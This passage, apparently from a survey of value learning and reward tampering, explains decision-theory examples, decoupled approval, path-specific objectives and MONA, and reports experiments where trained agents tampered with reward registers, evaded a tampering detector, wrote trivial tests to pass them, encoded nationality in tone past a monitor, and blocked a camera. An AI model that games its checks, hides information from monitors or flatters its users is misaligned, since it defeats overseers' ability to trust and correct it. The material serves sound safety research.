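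| | She wrote "banker" | She wrote "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The child chooses X | 9 | 0 |
| The child chooses Y | 10 | 1 |

If the child treats its choice as evidence of what the note says, X has an expected score of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 and Y has 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If it treats the note as independent of its choice and gives "banker" probability p, X has an expected score of 9p and Y has 9p + 1, so Y is better by 1 whatever p is. The table has the same numbers as the earlier case in which asking the mother carried a penalty, but the goal now exists before the child chooses, instead of being determined by which parent it asks.

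The parent only needs to judge character with an accuracy above 5/9, or about 56%, for X to score higher. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems with this structure are fairly common, and give parents predicting their children's intentions as one example. They add that people may predict an AI much more accurately, because they may have its source code.

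### Two uses of "subjunctive"

In ordinary philosophical use, supposing something subjunctively means asking what would be the case if it were so. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, contrasts this with supposing that you have learned it. Learning that you own a Rolex and not a Timex is evidence that you are rich, but buying a Rolex instead of a Timex makes you poorer, because Rolexes cost more. Philosophers represent subjunctive supposition by imaging, which shifts probabilities only to reflect what an act would cause. If you are certain that your acts have no causal effect on some state, imaging leaves its probability unchanged. On this use, supposing that the child chooses X gives the child no new information about yesterday's note.

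Yudkowsky and Soares use the word more broadly. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. The parent has in effect built a model of the child's decision procedure. If that procedure had given a different output, an accurate model would have too, and she would have written a different note. Her errors weaken this dependence without removing it. A coincidental similarity doesn't create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

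The broader use requires reasoning about impossible cases. A fixed procedure gives only one output for a given input, so a child whose procedure outputs Y has to ask what would follow if it output X for the same input. This is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfying account of how to answer them, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

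In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks the difficulty is narrower than it seems. Someone who doesn't know which procedure she uses can ask what would happen if her procedure, whichever it is, chose X, and what she is supposing is an ordinary possibility. The supposition becomes impossible only for an agent that is certain which procedure it runs. Few people are in that position, but a program that can read its own source code may be. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks the problem can be solved even then, but leaves open which solution is best.

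### How three decision theories treat a past prediction

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory conditions the probability of each prediction on its own act. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one. An agent that follows causal decision theory assigns each prediction the same probability whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes is then always worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

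Functional decision theory is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. Its followers imagine their decision procedure giving each possible output, and imagine everything that depends subjunctively on that output changing with it. This includes the prediction, so they take one box.

In the note example, the evidential and functional children both choose X. They would choose differently if the parent had based the note on an inherited trait instead of a prediction. Suppose she wrote "banker" for a child with the trait, and 90% of the children who choose X have it, compared with 10% of those who choose Y. Choosing X is still evidence of a "banker" note, so the evidential child still chooses X. The functional child does not, because the trait doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure.

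| How the parent settled the goal | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the choice yesterday | X | Y | X |
| Went by an inherited trait | X | Y | Y |
| Will write the note after seeing the choice | X | X | X |

(Some refined versions of evidential decision theory choose Y in the trait case, but they also choose Y when the parent predicts.)

The causal child looks like the safest value learner in the table, but only once the note exists. If it could bind itself to X before the parent made her prediction, it would, because the commitment would cause her to write "banker". Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent would readily commit in advance to taking one box if it could.

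### Why the usual argument for one box doesn't carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents that take one box end up richer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also presents a case in which the best action, X, is causally dominated by another action, Y. This means that Y does at least as well as X whatever the state of the rest of the world, and sometimes does better.

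In Newcomb's problem, though, both outcomes are in dollars and the agent wants dollars throughout. The child's scores of 8.1 for X and 1.9 for Y come mostly from different goals. A banker would rather have chosen Y, and so would a doctor. The comparison also depends on an arbitrary scale. If the designers multiplied every number in the doctor function by 20, a would-be doctor's preferences would stay the same. But Y would score 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the child would have no reason to choose X. So someone can accept that functional decision theory is right about money and still regard the child's choice of X as a fault in how it learns its goal.

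The parent might have had a good reason for her rule, for instance that children who naturally choose X tend to make good bankers. A child who chooses X for the sake of the note makes the rule unreliable.

Showing the agent its goal before it acts does not always help. Suppose the parent leaves the note open and bases it on what the child would do after reading "banker". A causal or evidential child that reads "banker" knows its goal and chooses Y. A functional child still chooses X, even though it scores 1 less than it would with Y. It compares whole patterns of response, and choosing X after "banker" and Y after "doctor" scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, against 1.9 for always choosing Y. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the analogous choice in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the agent can see the $1 million and still leaves the $1,000 behind. Kocurek reports that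 critics find this verdict highly counterintuitive.

The evidential child has the opposite problem and would give up as much as 6.2 to avoid learning its own goal. It expects 1.9 if it reads the note and 8.1 if it chooses X without reading, provided the parent foresees which it will do. Good's theorem on free evidence doesn't rule this out, because it covers only states whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does.

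### What the 2020 framework leaves out

In the framework of Armstrong and colleagues, an environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy, and the agent's prior over environments doesn't depend on the policy either. To fit the sealed note into this framework, a designer would naturally use two environments, one with a "banker" note and one with a "doctor" note, and let each determine the goal. The learning process is then uninfluenceable by definition, whatever prior the designer picks.

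The proof that uninfluenceable processes are also unriggable assumes that the prior over environments is the same for every policy. A parent who predicts the child's policy violates this assumption, so the theorem is sound but does not cover this case. In the example, the "banker" environment has probability 0.9 if the child's policy is X and 0.1 if it is Y. The average reward function is therefore 90% banker and 10% doctor under X, and the reverse under Y. The agent can steer the goal even though the goal depends only on a past fact, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires.

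A designer could also model the same statistics by treating the note as an observation that the choice produces, since the child opens it after choosing. "Banker" would then appear 90% of the time after X and 10% of the time after Y. In this model the child is again choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. The earlier formula for the gain gives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and subtracting what the child loses by choosing X leaves 6.2, the difference between 8.1 and 1.9. The model misrepresents the causation but gives the correct incentive, at least for an evidential or functional agent.

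### Which condition detects the problem

The case of the predicting parent violates Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics if the condition uses conditional probabilities, as Armstrong writes it. The expected probability of the banker function is 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y, and these can't both equal its present probability. The case satisfies a causal version of the condition, because intervening on the choice doesn't change the note. A subjunctive version gives 0.9 and 0.1 again, so the case violates it too.

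In the trait case, the agent still fails the evidential version but passes the causal and subjunctive versions. Designers therefore need the version that matches how their agent makes decisions. If they test a functional agent with the causal version, they will approve one that then chooses X. If they test it with the evidential version, they will reject it in the trait case, where it would have chosen Y anyway.

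Everitt and Hutter's test, which compares two predictions of the same reward, also detects the dependence but gives odd results. After X the agent expects a reward of 9 with probability 0.9, so X passes only if the prior for the banker function is 0.9, while Y passes only if that prior is 0.1. If the designers had set the prior to 0.9 because they trusted the reward after X, the agent could choose X but not Y.

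A more direct remedy might be to change how the agent scores its plans. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses Dewey's idea of evaluating a plan's expected outcomes with the agent's current estimate of the utility function, so that plans to seize the source of reward score poorly. With even odds on the two goals, a child that does this scores X at 4.5 and Y at 5.5 and chooses Y. But if it updates those odds on its own plan, the scores return to 8.1 and 1.9. An agent that always uses its present odds also sees no gain in asking about values, which is the defect in the naive Cake or Death problem.

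Demski and Garrabrant describe the wider aim as a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference to what people want that doesn't encourage the agent to tamper with the place where those values are stored. The example of the predicting parent shows that protecting that place is not enough, because the child can influence the goal without touching the note or its author.

Demski's forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* also considers agents that seek human approval for each individual action instead of planning to maximise approval overall. A parent judging today's choice on its merits would approve of Y, which saves 1 under both goals. But the post questions whether anyone can trust these agents' learned model of human approval, and whether they can compete with agents that plan ahead.

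### Agents that learn by trial

An agent may have no explicit decision theory and just learn which actions earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies such agents in environments that respond directly to the agent's policy. One of its examples is close to value learning. People who know how a recommender system works may avoid a cat video they would enjoy, because they expect to see little else afterwards. The system uses their clicks as evidence of what they want, and they choose what to click by predicting how the system will respond.

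Bell and colleagues prove that a learner which keeps exploring and learns to estimate each action's value accurately can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions are the best available given that the agent follows it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because an agent known to take one box would gain by taking both.

Suppose the child now faces a new note every day, and the parent predicts its policy. If the child chooses X with probability x, she writes "banker" with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. Under any fixed policy, Y earns 1 more than X, so the child can settle only on Y. It then averages 1.9, although always choosing X would average 8.1. The child avoids steering its goal only because it fails to find the highest-scoring policy. Correcting that failure, as Bell and colleagues hope to do, would give the child a reason to choose X.

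The protection also depends on what the parent predicts. If she predicts each actual choice with 90% accuracy, including the child's random experiments, the child will find that X earns 8.1 and Y earns 1.9, and will settle on X. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary model without policy dependence can represent this version. They consider prediction of the policy more realistic for AI, because people who know a program's code can work out the probabilities of its choices even when it chooses at random.

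### Whether a default policy removes the influence

Designers could define the goal as whatever the parent would have written if the child had followed a fixed default policy. The result depends on when the default replaces the child's own policy. If the replacement happens today, the note stays the same because it is already in the envelope. The goal is then the one in the actual note, and an evidential or functional child still scores X at 8.1 and Y at 1.9.

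The envelope instruction based on a hypothetical in which nobody switches the agent on has the same gap. If the author studied the agent's code and wrote the goal before anyone switched the agent on, leaving it off would not have changed what she wrote.

The default has to be in place before the parent makes her prediction. Suppose it is to choose Y. She would then have written "banker" with probability 0.1, whatever the real child does, so X scores 0.9 and Y scores 1.9. If the default is to choose X, the probability is 0.9 and the scores are 8.1 and 9.1. The child chooses Y in both cases, and the designers' choice of default determines which goal it probably has. (This assumes that the child's choice reveals nothing about the mistakes she would have made.)

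An ordinary causal model is enough for this repair when the parent studied the particular agent, because installing a different program would have changed what she studied. If she worked out what programs of this kind do before anyone built this one, a causal model isn't enough, and the designers would have to say what she would have concluded had the same procedure given a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no formal method for inferring such dependencies from observation and experiment, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

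## Collecting feedback that the agent's executed actions cannot alter

Most of the designs so far assume an agent with explicit beliefs about its goal, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may have no value estimate that designers can read or correct. Training makes an action more likely when a high score follows it, so if tampering raises the score, the agent will learn to tamper. Designers can change which scores count in training, and which actions get credit for them, without modifying the agent's beliefs.

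### Asking about one action and executing another

In this literature, approval is the score a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. An agent trained on approval can therefore be myopic, choosing the action with the highest expected approval now without adding up later scores. But if the agent receives the score after acting, the action may already have altered it.

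One remedy is for the agent to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for her score before acting, but this is too slow to be practical. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a faster method with a similar effect. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It executes one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Her score changes only how likely the agent is to choose the query action in future.

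Suppose an agent can work or tamper, and currently does each half the time. The supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0. Executing the tampering action adds 10 to the next recorded score, whatever the query was.

| Query | Recorded score if the agent works | Recorded score if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent always requests feedback on the action it has just executed. It receives a score of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. If the decoupled agent tampers half the time, it receives an average score of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and learns to work. Tampering is equally likely to coincide with either query, so it adds 5 to both averages. More generally, if the agent tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so the average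 for working is always higher by 1.

Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for policy gradients, a standard family of training algorithms. After a query k, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters by the recorded score times g(k), the direction that makes k more likely. If δ(k) is the true score and c is the corruption, the expected movement is

E(δ(k) × g(k)) + E(c) × E(g(k)).

The second term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. One factor, the average of g(k), is zero because the action probabilities must always sum to 1. This leaves only the first term, which is the movement that honest scores would have produced.

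In the example, g is 1/2 for a query about tampering and −1/2 for a query about working. The ordinary agent moves by an average of (10 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2)/2 = 2.25 towards tampering. The decoupled agent moves by an average of (0 + 10 − 1 − 11)/8 = −0.25, so it moves away from tampering by the same amount as it would with no corruption.

A version based on Q-learning must also correct for updating some actions' estimates more often than others, because the agent asks more often about the action it currently favours. Without this correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering.

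### Corruption that favours the action that caused it

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Some other kinds of tampering are also harmless in the example. If tampering holds the recorded score at 10, working averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5, so the agent still learns to work, though more slowly.

But suppose the tampering action installs a device that adds 10 to the feedback only when the query is about tampering. The average feedback is then 1 for working and 10p for tampering, where p is the probability that the agent tampers. An agent that already tampers more than 10% of the time will learn to tamper more, and one that tampers less will learn to work. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and admit their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method still works if the agent rarely tries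 these actions, as the 10% threshold suggests, but leave a general proof to future work.

An action may well influence people in a self-aggrandizing way, meaning that they come to rate that same action more highly. Uesato and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a personal assistant that changes its user's preferences to make her easier to satisfy. Decoupling cancels the effect if she becomes more generous in scoring everything. But if being flattered gives her a taste for flattery, she raises her scores only for flattery, and the assistant learns to flatter her.

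### Apples and movable scores

The 2020 experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. REALab stores the agent's feedback in registers, each made of two blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can change the number by pushing or throwing a block.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent unlocks the door by standing on a sensor, and the episode ends when it takes the large apple. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

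| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

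Much of the improvement came from myopic approval alone, without decoupling. The approval agents collected apples as intended and tampered only when they came across a register on the way, since they had no reason to seek one out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

The detector did worse than either method. It worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

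These results come from favourable conditions. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more accurate than a person would be. *REALab* (2020) also notes that the registers are less involved in its tasks than people are in real ones, which makes tampering less likely. Each figure averages only two training runs.

### Leaving one kind of effect out of the score

While decoupled approval protects a score, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to protect any variable designers can name, such as a user's political views. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose.

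Designers first choose a default action, d. To score an action a, they simulate its consequences but replace the delicate variable, Z, with the values it would have taken after d. The score is the expected reward in this simulation, so it includes every effect of a except those that run through Z.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans as if the person would still be blocking the path after a push. Pushing them therefore gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

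If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushed the person in without planning to. They scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for each push. The path-specific agent averaged 0.9, and the ordinary agent averaged −1.

The default has the same role here as in counterfactual reward modelling. Farquhar and colleagues treat counterfactual reward modelling, decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation as special cases of their own design.

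The simulation is the difficult part. Experiments alone cannot measure the score, except for effects within a single step, because the same intermediate event may carry both permitted and excluded effects, and no experiment can make the event happen for the permitted effects but not for the excluded ones. Designers therefore need a good simulator or further assumptions. Without either, they can guess how the variable would normally develop or freeze it at its present value.

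### Removing an incentive without preventing the influence

A path-specific agent has no reason to change the delicate variable, but it may change it anyway. Suppose a system recommends one article today and one tomorrow, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Suppose also that reading about politics today would raise the user's chance of clicking on politics tomorrow to 90%. If she doesn't read about politics today, her chances stay the same.

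| Chance of a click today | Ordinary score for politics, then for cooking | Path-specific score for politics, then for cooking | Path-specific choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics 60%, cooking 65% | 1.5, 1.3 | 1.25, 1.3 | Cooking |
| Politics 70%, cooking 65% | 1.6, 1.35 | 1.4, 1.35 | Politics |

The ordinary system recommends politics in both cases. In the first, it passes over an item the user is more likely to click today in order to change what she wants tomorrow, which the path-specific system does not do. In the second, politics is the better choice for today alone, so the path-specific system recommends it too, and her preferences shift just as much.

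A rule against influencing her preferences would exclude politics in both cases. But it might stop the system from doing anything useful, since people's interests respond to nearly everything they read. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept side effects. They say their method is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no way to prove that a variable is stable.

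In the paper's own experiment, the delicate variable was user preferences, which were unstable. Small neural networks learned to recommend ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones sped it up because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

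Designers also have to decide which variables to protect. In this experiment, they protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. If designers leave a supervisor's trust in the agent unprotected, the agent keeps its incentive to win that trust by any means that work.

### Rewarding a step by its forecast worth

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method for agents whose plans people may not be able to evaluate (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved score through several steps that would not earn it separately. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it.

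Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Rewards that actually arrive later don't count towards it. The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing what the action led to.

Ordinary training and MONA give different incentives to an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose an overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, and gives both a thorough set and a trivial set a score of 0.1. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the overseer's score, crediting the first step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests.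 MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to weaken the tests, but it also has no reason to make them thorough unless the overseer's forecast rewards thoroughness.

Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent executes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current state and current scores, but not later ones. In REALab, the approval agents without decoupling had much the same incentives, and they tampered with registers they could reach.

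### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and had two steps per episode.

The first was the testing task, with 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt described it as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Each method was used in ten training runs. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs passed while doing badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

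In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

Both methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. But the ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed and was about the best possible without using nationality.

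The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecast, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

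Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures from the data the MONA team released for neural networks trained on this task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures confirm the original results but are not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training.

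In another environment, a series of auctions, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried various ways of signalling to each other but never settled on collusion, so this environment produced no useful comparison with MONA.

### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

An overseer could make better forecasts by watching what happens next, but this can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial in which a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision. The summary received the score for that decision. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy through tone. It could do this without coordinating with its own later decisions, because the fixed copy would complete the hack.

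Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help her complete the task herself, but this excludes any plan she couldn't carry out. They expect that designers should often have her judge instead how useful the action looks if the agent continues from there. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score without telling her why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to wait for the actual result, which turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning.

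Heath tested approval from small statistical models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a blocked camera. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely does anything has little chance to cheat, so the result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

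### Misleading the supervisor with the proposal

All these methods can fail when the agent's description of an action is misleading. In the example of working and tampering, suppose the query makes tampering sound like routine maintenance, and the supervisor gives it 2 instead of 0. Decoupling cannot help, because she makes the same mistake whichever action the agent executes. Tampering therefore scores 1 more than working on average, and the agent learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval, which rules this case out.

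MONA stops an agent from learning to deceive the overseer now to win approval at a later step, but not from learning to deceive her about the step she is scoring. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot fix sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, because one flattering reply is enough to win approval. They also warn that letting an agent explain its proposals may make single-step hacks more likely, although an explanation could help the overseer judge an unfamiliar plan. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with better supervision methods.

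A path-specific objective could, in principle, treat the supervisor's judgement as delicate and score the proposal as she would have without the agent's persuasion. But she has to read the proposal to score it, so the designers would need a model of her that responds to the proposal's content but not to its persuasive effect. The two are hard to separate because sound arguments also persuade people.

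Effects on the supervisor can also build up as a by-product of ordinary work. Suppose she reads a hundred reports, approves them all, and starts to read less carefully. MONA gives the agent no credit for the easier approval that follows, so the agent has no incentive to wear down her attention. But her attention has still declined, so a careless report may now score as well as a careful one, and training will then reward whichever is easier to produce.

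### Plans that the supervisor cannot foresee

Decoupled approval and MONA both rely on the supervisor to predict the consequences of actions. In decoupled approval, she must also judge actions whose results she never sees, because the agent executes a different action.

At every step, a MONA agent can choose the action the expert rates highest, even if she would not have thought of it herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert if her approval of an action equals the score she would expect to reach by taking over after it.

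A MONA agent can still miss good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could learn such a move. In 2025 they recommended closer monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time, except where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures.

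A path-specific agent can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but its objective excludes any benefit that comes from its influence on the protected variable. For example, a tutoring program that treats a pupil's interests as delicate is not rewarded for making her curious about mathematics, however much she would later gain from it.

Designers can let a MONA agent plan a few steps ahead and rely on approval for anything beyond that. Planning further ahead usually improves performance and leaves more room for hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues construct an exception in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

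The performance lost by relying on forecasts is hard to measure, because an unexpectedly high score can come from either a brilliant plan or tampering. Suppose an expert expects a safe move to be worth 5 and a sacrifice to be worth 3, but the sacrifice would lead to a recorded score of 20 through moves she would never find. Ordinary training teaches the agent to make the sacrifice. MONA teaches it to play safe whether the 20 comes from a brilliant plan or a tampered score, because the expert's forecast for the sacrifice is 3 in both cases.
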